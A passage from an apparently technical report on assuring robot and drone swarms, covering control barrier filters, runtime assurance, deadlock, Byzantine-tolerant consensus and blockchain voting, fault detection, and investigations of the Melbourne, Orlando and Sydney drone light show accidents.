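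A cautious designer could treat every neighbour as an obstacle that won't brake. The safe closing speed at 12 metres then falls from 12.6 to 8.9 metres per second, provided the neighbour keeps a constant velocity. This protects against a drone whose controller has frozen, but it also makes every drone keep a greater distance from working neighbours, which is a drawback in a dense swarm.

### Experiments with barriers

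Wang and colleagues gave eight wheeled robots a controller that sent them straight across a confined space to swap places, with no collision avoidance of its own. All eight reached their goals without colliding when the safety filter was on. In simulations of 20 robots, the swap took much longer when each robot ran its own filter than when a central computer coordinated them.

Barriers were tested for longer at the Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology where small robots run programs that outside researchers send over the internet. *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes a filter that applies to all users' code by default. A user can bypass it only if the robots lose little enough energy in collisions during 50 simulated runs. The filter runs on a central server with an overhead camera, so it doesn't depend on the robots' own sensors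 or on agreement between the robots.

This worked for thousands of experiments, but not perfectly. Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt (2019), in *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed*, report that lost messages and slipping wheels could still cause collisions, so a person had to flag the affected experiments for another run. Their improved filter requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst disturbance in a specified set. In the example of the wall, if the robot might move 0.1 metres per second faster than commanded, the filter would reduce its speed limit by that amount. They report that this was effective in a long-term experiment, but the guarantee covers only disturbances in the specified set.

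Finding a barrier by hand is hard for machines with complicated dynamics. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains one neural network as the barrier and another as the controller. Both take a graph of a robot's neighbours as input, so they work with any number of neighbours. Zhang and colleagues prove that a function meeting their conditions keeps a swarm of any size safe. But they don't prove that the trained network meets those conditions, and they say doing so would be difficult, if not impossible.

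The networks were trained with eight simulated agents and tested with up to 1,024. In tests with more than 1,000 agents, over 80% never collided with anything. This was a higher share than the other methods tested achieved, but at 80%, about 200 of 1,024 agents would have collided. In a roomier space with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the agents reached their goals safely.

Six real drones then swapped places 32 times without a collision. By the calculation used for test runs without failures, this rules out collision rates above about 9% per trial. A laptop computed the drones' commands and fixed base stations supplied their positions, which is help that an outdoor swarm might lack.

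### Runtime assurance and a trusted backup

A barrier filter adjusts commands little by little. Runtime assurance is a broader approach in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and overrides it when a safety limit is near, often by switching to a simple backup controller. The backup might stop the drone, land it or send it home.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. A drone flying at 15 m/s towards a geofence, a boundary it must not cross, needs 28 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If switching to the backup takes half a second, the monitor must act at least 36 metres from the fence.

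The standards body ASTM covers this approach in its standard F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), was for unmanned aircraft. The revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage, such as commercial software that was not developed to aerospace standards. ASTM still requires the assurance components to meet the level of rigour set by a safety assessment. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the idea to learned components, which may still behave unexpectedly, and aims to stop that behaviour from affecting safety.

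In a swarm, the backup also has to be safe for the neighbours. If a fault makes every drone return home at once, they could converge on the same landing site. Stopping can also be dangerous when drones brake at different rates. Suppose two drones fly in line at 12 m/s, and the leader can brake at 6 m/s² but the follower at only 2 m/s². The collision barrier above is satisfied at any gap over 2 metres, because the gap isn't shrinking. But if both brake to a standstill, the leader travels 12 metres and the follower 36, so they need a gap of 26 metres to stay 2 metres apart.

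Wang and colleagues therefore offer a stricter barrier that always leaves every robot room to stop. If the optimisation has no solution, the robot brakes to a halt and waits until there is one. In a simulation with two robots, this filter intervened for 5.4 seconds in total, compared with 4.5 for the standard one. That seems a small increase in exchange for a backup that always exists, although a fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air and would need a different backup.

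### How filters fail

**Deadlock.** When two robots meet head-on, each controller commands forward motion and each filter blocks it. The smallest change that keeps the robots safe may be to stop them. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) describes deadlocked robots as stopped short of their goals until something intervenes. Two cloakroom robots stuck this way in a doorway would satisfy the limit on collisions but violate the limit on standing still.

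A nudge can free deadlocked robots, but *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) points out that they may fall back into deadlock. Random nudges can also work against each other. Wang and colleagues' robots instead follow a shared traffic rule that makes them all circle clockwise round one another. The rule doesn't help a robot that has no safe way to move, and it doesn't rule out livelock.

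Crowding makes deadlock more likely. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, fewer agents reached their goals as density rose, probably because of deadlocks. With a rival method that rewarded agents for reaching their goals, nearly all of them did, but they collided more.

Recent work tries to prevent deadlock instead of resolving it afterwards. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) addresses robots without a central controller. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) consider warehouse robots whose corridors cross. A table of preferences sets how strongly each robot yields to each of the others, and they derive conditions under which deadlock can't occur. They tested the method in simulation. It relies on a central controller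 that knows every robot's position and speed, so it doesn't yet solve the problem for a swarm.

Safety conditions can conflict. A robot with neighbours closing in from both sides may have to move left to avoid one and right to avoid the other. The conditions can also require more braking than the robots are capable of. After their 0.2-second delay, the two drones in the example would need to brake at a combined 9.6 m/s², but they can manage only 8 m/s².

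A filter can respond by relaxing the condition slightly, at a penalty. Rostomyan and colleagues do this and enlarge the safety margin to compensate. They show that raising the penalty can't remove all the relaxation, because some of it comes from the robots' limited braking. The margin therefore has to reflect the robots' actual brakes, including worn ones.

A filter relies on the robots' estimated positions, so errors in those estimates can make it allow unsafe motion. If satellite positioning is wrong by up to 3 metres for each drone, two drones that appear to be 12 metres apart may be only 6 metres apart. The filter would let them approach each other at 12.6 metres per second when the safe limit is 8. An error that shifts both drones equally leaves the distance between them correct, but it can still put both on the wrong side of a geofence. A monitor that uses the same faulty position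 as the controller won't detect the error.

Designers can add a margin for the largest expected error or accept a small probability of collision. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) takes the second approach, using probabilistic barriers. Small probabilities add up across the pairs in a swarm. Thirty drones form 435 pairs, and if each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of colliding during a flight, the chance of at least one collision would be 35%.

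### Which requirements fit a barrier

A barrier suits requirements that depend on quantities the robots can measure and change in time, such as separation, geofences and speed limits, as long as their assumptions hold. The cloakroom robots, for example, must slow to 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a person. A robot driving at 0.5 metres per second and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared needs half a second to slow to that limit. If a person walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second, it has to start braking when they are 3.9 metres apart, or farther apart if a child is running towards it.

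The requirement that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still is poorly suited to enforcement during operation, because no robot knows how many are standing still and collision filters may force robots to stop. A collision barrier also doesn't ensure that the robots deliver any jackets, since they can avoid collisions by never moving.

A filter can keep an armed drone inside an area on a map and disarm it after a set time, but it can't measure whether a target is lawful in the way it measures distance. A designer could make the filter block an attack unless an image classifier is at least 95% confident that the target is a tank. The filter would still allow an attack on an ambulance if the classifier were 99% confident that it was a tank.

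## Allowing for faulty, lying and hijacked members

Most ways of coordinating a swarm rely on members doing their part. For example, a collision barrier that shares the braking between two drones works only if both brake. A member that half works, or that an enemy controls, still influences its neighbours. Engineers have often argued that a few failures matter little because a swarm has many members and can lose some, but this holds only for members that disappear.

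### Dead robots and robots with dead motors

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined the argument for a swarm that had to travel to a beacon and surround it. The robots ran a version of the beta algorithm, so they stayed together by turning back when they were about to lose radio contact. Winfield and Nembrini listed what could break in a robot and worked out what would happen to the swarm if it broke in a few robots, meaning under 5% of them:

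| What fails | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|
| Motors | The robot can hold the others back |
| Communications | The robot wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle |
| Avoidance sensors | The robot may hit obstacles or the beacon |
| Beacon sensor | Almost none |
| Control software | At worst, the same as a motor or communications failure |
| Everything | None, apart from the loss of the robot |

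A robot that fails completely does the least harm, because the others drive round it. But a robot with dead motors and a working radio keeps broadcasting its presence, so its neighbours count it as a member and turn back to avoid losing it. This can hold the whole swarm in place. Winfield and Nembrini considered six faults and five swarm behaviours, and found this effect in 6 of the 30 combinations. Another 9 had minor effects and 15 had none. These counts don't show how likely each effect is, because some faults are more common than others, and the motors are probably the robot's least reliable part.

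Anchoring changes the arithmetic of redundancy. If a swarm could succeed with a single working robot, adding robots would always make it more reliable. But if one anchored robot can stop the swarm, each extra robot is another chance of failure. Let p₁ be a robot's chance of losing only its motors and p₆ its chance of failing completely. Winfield and Nembrini's formula for the swarm's reliability is

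R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

With p₁ = 0.1% and p₆ = 10%, reliability peaks at three or four robots. It is 99.6% for three robots, but falls to 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. Winfield and Nembrini warn against taking the best size literally, because three robots are too few for the task and a swarm can sometimes pull free of an anchor.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured how long pulling free takes. They used ten e-pucks moving towards an infrared beacon under a related rule. No robot can tell which direction the beacon is in. But robots that can see it keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others, and this difference moves the group towards it. The effect needs at least five robots. Bjerknes and Winfield made robots fail on purpose and timed how long the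 rest took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 s |
| One robot, completely | 387 s |
| Two robots, completely | 453 s |
| One robot, motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 s, but only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

Larger swarms take longer to escape because they are wider and move more slowly. Bjerknes and Winfield calculate that escape takes about 88 seconds per robot in the swarm. Larger swarms also have proportionally more failures per hour, so the number of failures during one escape grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, about 0.3 robots fail during an escape in a swarm of 10, 4.6 in a swarm of 40 and 26 in a swarm of 100.

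Bjerknes and Winfield assume that the swarm can cope if no more than 10% of its robots fail in that time. The chance of staying within this limit is about 90% with 20 robots but 50% with 40. If the robots last 24 hours on average, a swarm of 70 has a 90% chance.

The figure of 40 robots is probably too pessimistic. The eight hours come from a study of 13 robots of other makes and cover every kind of failure, but the model treats each failure as the worst kind. If only one failure in ten left a robot with dead motors and a working signal, the same calculation would give a swarm of 40 more than a 99.9% chance. The 10% tolerance is also a guess, based on trials with ten robots. But Bjerknes and Winfield are right that one counterexample refutes the claim that swarms are automatically robust. An assurer should ask for the rate of each partial fault separately.

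A simple remedy would be for a robot to switch off its signal when it notices that its wheels aren't moving it. This would turn the most harmful fault into the least harmful one, but the robot would have to diagnose itself correctly. Winfield and Nembrini suggest that neighbours could identify and isolate the robot instead, somewhat like an immune system.

### How many liars a swarm can tolerate

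A Byzantine member behaves arbitrarily, either because it is faulty or because an enemy controls it. It may send false messages or tell different neighbours different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that, without unforgeable signatures, a swarm can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine. A swarm therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one Byzantine member, and a swarm of 100 can tolerate at most 33.

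To see why, suppose a swarm has three members, and A tells B and C which way to go. B and C then compare what they heard. B heard "north", but C reports that A said "south". Either C is lying or A told them different things, and B can't tell which. If A is honest, B has to go north, so B's rule must be to follow A. By the same reasoning, C must follow A too. But if A is the traitor and told C "south", the two honest members go in different directions. With a fourth member, the honest ones can agree on a direction by majority. Unforgeable signatures would also help, because C could show B the order that A signed.

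Many swarm tasks require members to agree on a number, such as a heading or a height, and they usually do this by repeatedly averaging with their neighbours. Under plain averaging, a single member that never changes its value can eventually bring everyone else to it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a simple defence. If a member may have up to F misbehaving neighbours, then in each round it:

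1. sorts the values it hears;
2. discards the F largest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F, and does the same with the smallest values below its own;
3. averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose a member holding 10 hears 9, 11, 12 and a false 100. Plain averaging gives 28.4. With F = 1, the member discards 100 and 9, then averages 10, 11 and 12 to get 11. This is slightly above 10.5, the average of the honest values, because the discarded 9 was honest.

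As long as no honest member has more than F liars near it, every honest member's value stays within the range of the honest members' starting values. A liar can still pull the swarm anywhere within that range. If honest drones start with preferred heights between 40 and 60 metres, the method prevents them from agreeing on 5 metres, but a liar could still lead them to agree on 41. The method is therefore adequate only if every height in the range is safe.

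### The links that resilient averaging needs

Discarding values also removes information that the swarm needs to reach agreement. For example, suppose eight members form two groups of four, and each member hears everyone in its own group and two members of the other. One group holds the value 10 and the other holds 20. With F = 2, each member discards both values from the other group, so the groups never agree, even though no member is lying.

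LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduce a stricter measure than the number of links. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. If each member has at most F liars among its neighbours, (2F + 1)-robustness is enough for agreement, even if the liars tell different neighbours different things. Each member then needs at least three neighbours to allow for one liar among them, and seven to allow for three. If everyone can hear everyone, the exact condition for this method reduces to the classical requirement of more than three members per liar. If each liar must also send the same value to all its neighbours, more than two members per liar is enough.

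A moving swarm can easily lose this robustness. Drones passing through a gap in single file may each hear only the one ahead and the one behind. If their values rise from front to back and F = 1, every drone discards everything it hears. The honest members can still reach agreement if the swarm becomes robust again at regular enough intervals. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 members, one of them malicious, and removed about half the links in nine of every ten rounds. The honest members still agreed, but more slowly.

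Robustness is hard to check. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient method for an arbitrary network, and checking every pair of groups among 30 members means checking about 100 trillion pairs. Drones can't do this in flight, so a designer has to ensure robustness in advance by choosing their radio range and spacing. An r-robust network stays r-robust when a new member joins and listens to at least r existing ones, but this result doesn't cover links that break as members move.

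### Shared records and tokens

Resilient averaging limits the effect of a lying robot's reports but doesn't remove the robot from the swarm. A blockchain can help to exclude it. Each robot keeps a copy of a shared record, in which every new block includes a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would invalidate every later block. The record can also hold a smart contract, a program that all the robots run in the same way.

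In *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (2018), Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo tested a blockchain-based approach on a swarm making a collective decision. It clearly outperformed an existing method when some of the robots were Byzantine. Their 2020 paper, *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, reported that the approach can also stop one attacker from posing as many robots.

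*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) adds a financial penalty. The robots have to estimate what share of a floor's tiles are white. A robot pays a deposit in tokens to submit an estimate, and earns tokens if the estimate is close enough to the swarm's current average. A robot that keeps submitting outliers runs out of tokens and can no longer submit estimates.

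*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested this scheme in simulation with eight robots on a floor that was 25% white, while new robots kept joining. When the swarm started healthy and a robot that always reported 0% joined every two minutes, the estimate stayed correct. When half the original robots were Byzantine, the scheme failed, even though every newcomer was honest. The scheme accepted only estimates within 10 percentage points of the average, so once the Byzantine robots had pushed the average close to zero, it rejected correct estimates. It also failed against robots that shifted the average gradually while staying within the tolerance.

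According to the news site Rocking Robots, the extra processing, memory and storage that the token economy needs are manageable. Delay may be the bigger problem. In Zakir and colleagues' version, the robots add at most one block every 15 seconds, and fewer when they are out of contact. A drone flying at 8 metres per second covers 120 metres in that time, so a blockchain may suit decisions about who belongs to the swarm but is far too slow for avoiding collisions.

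### Voting members out

In Zakir and colleagues' own method, each robot votes by privately listing the members it suspects, and the smart contract removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. Newcomers can't vote until they have submitted a set number of valid estimates, which was one or ten in the experiments.

The hardest test started with 12 honest robots. Byzantine robots then arrived in pairs, with two more joining after every removal. With a probation of ten estimates, the Byzantine share rose as high as 80% but ended below a third. The swarm could recover because most of the liars didn't yet have a vote. With a probation of one estimate, the liars voted out honest robots, and their share reached 100% in some runs. No new Byzantine robots joined in the last 15 minutes, so the test is evidence that a swarm can recover after an infiltration stops, but not that it can withstand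 one indefinitely. The researchers ran each setting ten times in simulation and a smaller version once per setting on real robots, with similar trends.

The robots also removed honest members. The white tiles were clustered, so a robot that had spent its time in a white corner honestly reported too high a figure. The voting rule also treated nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, but honest robots produce these too as the swarm approaches agreement.

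### Detecting faults and raising false alarms

Other methods monitor what a robot does instead of what it reports. IRIDIA's *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* describes robots that flash their lights in time with their neighbours, so a robot that stops flashing stands out. This detects completely dead robots, which do the least harm, but a robot with dead motors and working lights would probably keep flashing.

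In a thesis on fault detection, Millard proposed that each robot simulate how its neighbours should behave and treat a large difference from their observed behaviour as a fault. This could detect dead motors, but simulated behaviour can differ from real behaviour even in healthy robots, a problem known as the reality gap. If the simulation is inaccurate, a strict threshold flags healthy robots as faulty, and loosening it lets real faults go undetected.

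Even a good detector raises many false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose one robot in 100 is faulty, and each check detects 95% of faulty robots but also flags 1% of healthy ones. For every 100 robots, a round of checks then flags about one healthy robot and one faulty one. If the robots check once a minute and the errors are independent, a healthy robot has a 45% chance of a false alarm within an hour, so a swarm that expelled every flagged robot would lose nearly half its healthy members in that time.

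Requiring several neighbours to agree that a robot is faulty greatly reduces false alarms if their errors are independent. If each observer has a 1% false alarm rate, a majority vote of five lowers it to about one in 100,000. But neighbours often make the same mistake. A healthy robot that stops to let a person pass may look broken to all five. It would be safer to respond in stages, for example by ignoring a suspect's messages while still avoiding collisions with it, and expelling it only after repeated failures.

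### Captured members and misleading surroundings

Reliability calculations usually assume that members fail independently. If each of 100 robots independently had a 1% chance of being Byzantine, the chance of 34 or more being Byzantine would be practically zero. This calculation doesn't hold against an enemy, because members of a swarm usually run the same software. A flaw that exposes one may expose them all, and adding more members doesn't help.

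A signature shows which robot sent a message, but a captured robot has a genuine key and can sign false messages. Once the enemy controls enough members, the votes and averages meant to protect the swarm start to harm it, because the votes expel honest robots and the averages discard honest values.

Using several independently written versions of the software would reduce how many members one flaw exposes. With three versions in equal numbers, a flaw in one would give the enemy a third of the swarm, which is already too many under the classical limit. Four would leave some margin but give engineers more combinations of controllers to verify. Each robot can also have restrictions that no message from another member can change, such as a geofence that a separate processor enforces using the robot's own sensors. These restrictions hold even if every neighbour is lying, unless the enemy has captured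 that processor too.

People can also keep control of the rules. Zakir and colleagues suggest that humans set the voting thresholds and the conditions for an emergency pause, while the robots make routine decisions. A compulsory delay before any rule change takes effect would give a supervisor time to reject a malicious change. The supervisor would need a working link to the swarm to do this, and an enemy may be jamming it.

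An enemy can also disrupt a swarm by changing its surroundings, without touching any of the robots. Jung and colleagues' intruding drone, for example, made missions fail without altering any member's software. A healthy robot stuck in mud with its radio on can anchor a swarm just as one with dead motors can. If somebody repainted the floor in the tile experiment, the robots would all agree on a figure that was wrong for the original floor, even though none of them was lying.

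Voting and trimmed averages offer little protection against a change in the surroundings that deceives sensors, because they discount members that disagree with the rest, and all the members may be misled in the same way. A guarantee that a swarm tolerates 33 traitors in 100 doesn't cover this case, because the misled members aren't traitors. Comparing different kinds of sensor can help, since a change that deceives a camera may not deceive a laser rangefinder. The safety case should also state which surroundings its guarantees assume.

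## Reading the accident record of drone light shows

Drone light shows provide the largest public record of many drones flying close together. They offer little evidence about emergent behaviour, because each drone follows a centrally planned path and doesn't react to its neighbours. But they do test the hardware, positioning, procedures and safety limits that decentralised swarms also depend on.

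### Melbourne, July 2023

On 14 July 2023 an Australian company launched 500 drones for a show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427 of them in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated, and in ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, its final report, the investigators attribute the loss to wind. (An earlier ATSB notice gave the number lost as 440.)

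Each drone weighed 725 grams and flew through a series of timed waypoints, sometimes only about 1.5 metres from its neighbours. It had no sensors for avoiding them. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. The crew took their last reading, 7 metres per second, at ground level 13 minutes before launch. The pilot pointed out that the wind was probably stronger at the height of the show. The company's wind plan included the option of sending up a single drone to check, but the pilot didn't know this and it wasn't in the checklists.

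The pilot also had little time to think about the wind. A boat's mast stood in the swarm's way, and moving the show to avoid it took up 18 of the last 30 minutes. The harbour authority had closed the water to boats for only 15 minutes, so the show had to start on time or not at all. The last item on the checklist asked about the pilot's confidence, and the pilot answered "terrified", possibly as a joke. The rest took less than three minutes:

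| Seconds after the launch command | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | The wind reaches the 8 m/s limit |
| 20 | The wind reaches 9.9 m/s, and 85 drones report errors |
| 56 | The swarm sets off over the water, as programmed |
| 88 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but hasn't selected any drones |
| 93 | A second order reaches all the drones still in contact |
| 135 to 155 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

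The wind over the harbour reached 18.5 metres per second. The force of wind grows with the square of its speed, so this wind pushed on the drones about five times as hard as wind at the limit. At one point 397 drones were more than 0.8 metres from their planned positions, and some in the upper layers fell onto those below. The drones were ordered to hold position, but even at full power their motors couldn't both resist the wind and keep them up, so most sank into the harbour.

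The ground station showed the wind speed in a corner of the screen throughout the flight, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew it was there. The software had no alarm for wind above the limit, and the ATSB has recommended that the manufacturer add one. The ATSB also ruled out an attack, because the positions on the screen matched security camera footage and the drones had received no unexplained commands.

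At least 11 drones crossed the geofence. The software should make a drone turn back when this happens, and shut down its motors if it stays outside. But a drone can't turn back if the wind is too strong for it, and it keeps moving sideways as it falls after its motors stop. Operators therefore keep people out of an exclusion zone outside the fence. For a show at 120 metres, the company's rules required a zone 70 metres wide. The pilot had left only 47 to 54 metres between the fence and a public jetty. The ATSB calculated that wind at twice the drones' limit would have required more than 100 metres, so even a zone that followed the rules would have been too narrow.

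### Orlando, December 2024

On 21 December 2024, the American company Sky Elements launched about 500 drones in light wind at Lake Eola in Orlando. One of them hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, a few drones had failed to accept their launch data before the show. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi network and restarted the whole fleet. Every system then showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed.

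But the crew had never sent the file containing the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly, then collided as they moved into position for the first image. The operator also found that the show had been rotated by 7 degrees, which brought the geofence too close to the audience. The fence was set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, which reduced the safety area further.

The NTSB published its final report on the Lake Eola crash in September 2026. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reports that someone had entered the wrong centre point for the show, and that investigators blamed configuration errors and poor oversight. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) gives the resulting misalignment as 59 feet (18 metres). A rotation of just 7 degrees would move a point 150 metres from the pivot by about the same distance.

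The drone that hit the boy had climbed to about 42 metres and hovered briefly before it came down. It crossed the geofence and struck him at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second). At that speed it would have covered the 4 metres between the two fence settings in 0.2 seconds, so the 18-metre misalignment probably mattered more than the wrong setting. The drone weighed almost 1 kilogram, so its kinetic energy was about 200 joules, over 300 times that of a loaded cloakroom robot moving at 0.5 metres per second.

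The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the others finish the show, judging that stopping them could create more danger. That decision may have been right, because shows have few good emergency options. The ATSB warns that ordering a whole swarm of the type flown in Melbourne to return home would probably cause many collisions, and holding position had failed in Melbourne. AERoS requires a way to shut down an entire swarm in an emergency, but an assurer also needs to check where the machines would end up and whether they could get there safely.

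### Sydney, May 2026

On 25 May 2026 the British company Skymagic lost 89 of 1,000 drones at Cockle Bay in Sydney. Nobody was hurt. *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions* (Clarke, 2026) reports that Skymagic attributed the accident to a change in the radio frequency the drones were using, and said that some made failsafe landings because their positions were no longer accurate enough. Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* quotes a fuller statement, in which the company says its pilots stopped the fleet in mid-air, assessed the problem and brought the unaffected drones home.

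This is the operator's account, and investigators have yet to confirm it. ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to finish it in the last quarter of the year. Skymagic's claim that no drone left the safety boundary still needs to be checked, because Cove, in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, reports that six landed on boardwalks and a bridge. Both could be true if the boundary included those places, but then it matters whether anyone was allowed to stand there.

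### Why adding drones does not add safety

Suppose each of 500 drones independently has a 1% chance of failing during a show. On average 5 would fail, and the chance of losing 20 or more would be less than one in three million. The chance of losing exactly 427 would be about one in 10⁷⁶⁵. Independent failures could explain the Melbourne accident only if the drones were extremely unreliable, but the pilot had completed more than 30 shows with this type of drone without incident. Losing hundreds of normally reliable drones at once suggests a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes many members fail.

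The shared cause was wind in Melbourne, wrong data in Orlando and, if Skymagic is right, a radio problem in Sydney. A shared cause doesn't have to bring down every drone. The Orlando and Sydney shows each lost about 9% of their fleets. In Orlando, the missing file affected the whole show, but most drones happened not to hit anything. Collisions can also spread the damage, since a falling drone may knock down another that was flying normally.

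Common causes limit the value of spares. Suppose a task needs only one working drone, and each drone has a 1% chance of failing. The table compares the chance of losing all of them when every failure is independent with the chance when a tenth of each drone's risk comes from an event that disables the whole group:

| Number of drones | All failures independent | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
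| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.10% |

In the last column, a second drone helps a lot, but further drones make almost no difference. To get below 0.1%, the user has to make the shared event rarer or less harmful. Extra drones can increase the danger to people underneath. The 427 drones lost in Melbourne weighed about 310 kilograms in total.

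Average losses can hide the risk of losing hundreds of drones in one show. Suppose each drone in a 500-drone show normally has an independent 1% chance of failing, but one show in 200 meets conditions that bring down 85% of its drones. These rare shows raise the average loss only from 5 drones to about 7, but they raise the chance of losing hundreds in one show from practically zero to one in 200.

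The same cause can make both a swarm and its safeguard fail. In Melbourne, the wind that pushed the drones out of position also made the exclusion zone too small, because the company had calculated the zone for wind within the drones' limit. In Orlando, the misalignment moved the geofence towards the audience along with the show. The fence would have been more independent if its coordinates had come from a survey of the crowd's edge and been entered separately from the show's centre point. An assurer should therefore list everything the swarm's members share, such as their position source, radio channel, mission data and failsafe program, and check which safeguards depend on the same things.

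A small test can reveal common causes of failure. If failures are independent, one drone's safe flight is almost no evidence about the other 499. But in Melbourne, as the ATSB points out, one drone sent to the show's height would very likely have met the same wind as the swarm. The crew had flown ten drones the evening before, when strong wind limited them to a hover at 10 metres. That test showed that the crew had programmed the wrong launch location, an error similar to the one in Orlando, in time to correct it.

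Both companies have since changed their procedures. The Melbourne operator now sends up individual drones to measure the wind and has set several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. Sky Elements says it requires signed checklists, independent checks of the show's settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. Both now require two approved or certified pilots at every show. A second pilot helps only if they check things independently, because two people were already at the controls in Melbourne and neither knew about the wind display.

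### Why there is no accident rate

Three known accidents can't be converted into an accident rate, either per show or per flight, because no reliable worldwide count of shows or flights seems to be public. Figures are available for single events, but they can't be scaled up to the industry. *How a spectacular aerial show brought Chinese drone tech to the fore* (Li, 2026) reports 71,207 drone flights over three days in Texas, by Sky Elements and Damoda, the manufacturer of the Melbourne drones. NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay* announced 22 shows of 1,000 drones each, but the organisers cancelled the remaining shows after the accident. The number of accidents is also uncertain, since an accident in which a few drones fall into a lake may never be investigated.

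Even with a good count, it would matter whether the unit was a drone flight or a launch. Suppose none of the 71,207 flights in Texas had failed. If the flights were independent, this would exclude failure rates above about 0.004% per flight, at 95% confidence. But a common cause of failure affects a whole launch. If about 10,000 drones flew at a time, there were only about seven launches, and seven clean launches exclude only rates above 35% per launch. A company that quotes its number of drone flights as evidence of safety makes its record look much stronger than it is.

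The Melbourne pilot had flown 32 shows and training flights, but an accident-free record of that length rules out only accident rates above about 9%. It is also weak evidence about safety in strong wind if the earlier flights took place in calmer weather. The company had never had to cancel a show because of wind, and ATSB thinks that such a record makes a crew more inclined to go ahead.

### What carries over to other swarms

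The same kinds of common cause could affect a decentralised swarm. For example, local rules would not correct a boundary that someone had entered in the wrong place.

Local sensing could help in some cases. Drones that detected one another might have avoided the collisions in Orlando despite the missing file. In Melbourne the drones used all their power trying to hold fixed positions over the harbour. A swarm that only had to keep its spacing could have drifted with the wind and perhaps stayed in the air, though it might have drifted over the crowd.

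In other ways a decentralised swarm would be harder to supervise. The Melbourne ground station could flag 397 drones as out of position because it had a planned position for each one. A swarm without planned paths has no such positions, so its operator would have to rely on measures of the whole group, such as its spread. Light shows provide no evidence about how much one displaced drone would disturb neighbours that react to it.

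The record could overstate or understate the risk for military swarms. Show drones are light and fly very close together, and those in Melbourne could not detect one another. A military drone built for strong wind and spaced 20 metres from its neighbours might easily cope with conditions that would wreck a show. But show operators can rehearse, postpone and clear the area below, while a military user may have to fly in bad weather over ground that nobody has cleared. An enemy can also deliberately make many drones fail at once, for example by jamming their radios. If Skymagic's explanation is right, a radio problem brought down 89 drones even though nobody was trying to jam them.

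Successful shows are less informative about autonomous swarms than accidents are. The record display of 33,615 drones is good evidence that operators can launch, position and communicate with that many machines at once, but it is no evidence that even 30 drones choosing their own paths would stay together or keep out of a forbidden area.

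## Being unpredictable to an enemy and predictable to a commander

The drones in a light show follow fixed paths, so anyone with the flight plan would know where to wait for them. A military swarm that predictable would be easy to ambush. But a commander who can't predict a swarm can't use it responsibly, and whatever helps the commander predict it would seem to help the enemy too.

Being unpredictable to an enemy conflicts only partly with being predictable to a commander, because the two need to predict different things. An enemy planning an ambush needs to know the swarm's path, while a commander needs to know what the swarm might hit and where it will never go. Arquilla and Ronfeldt, in *Swarming and the future of conflict*, describe swarming as "seemingly amorphous, but deliberately structured", though ideally a swarm would seem amorphous only to the enemy.

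### Random paths within fixed limits

Suppose a swarm has to cross a defended area by one of eight corridors, and the enemy can guard two. If the enemy knows which corridor the swarm will take, it intercepts the swarm every time. If the swarm picks a corridor at random with equal probability, the enemy intercepts it 25% of the time, whichever two it guards. Even an enemy with a copy of the swarm's program can do no better unless it learns which corridor the swarm picked.

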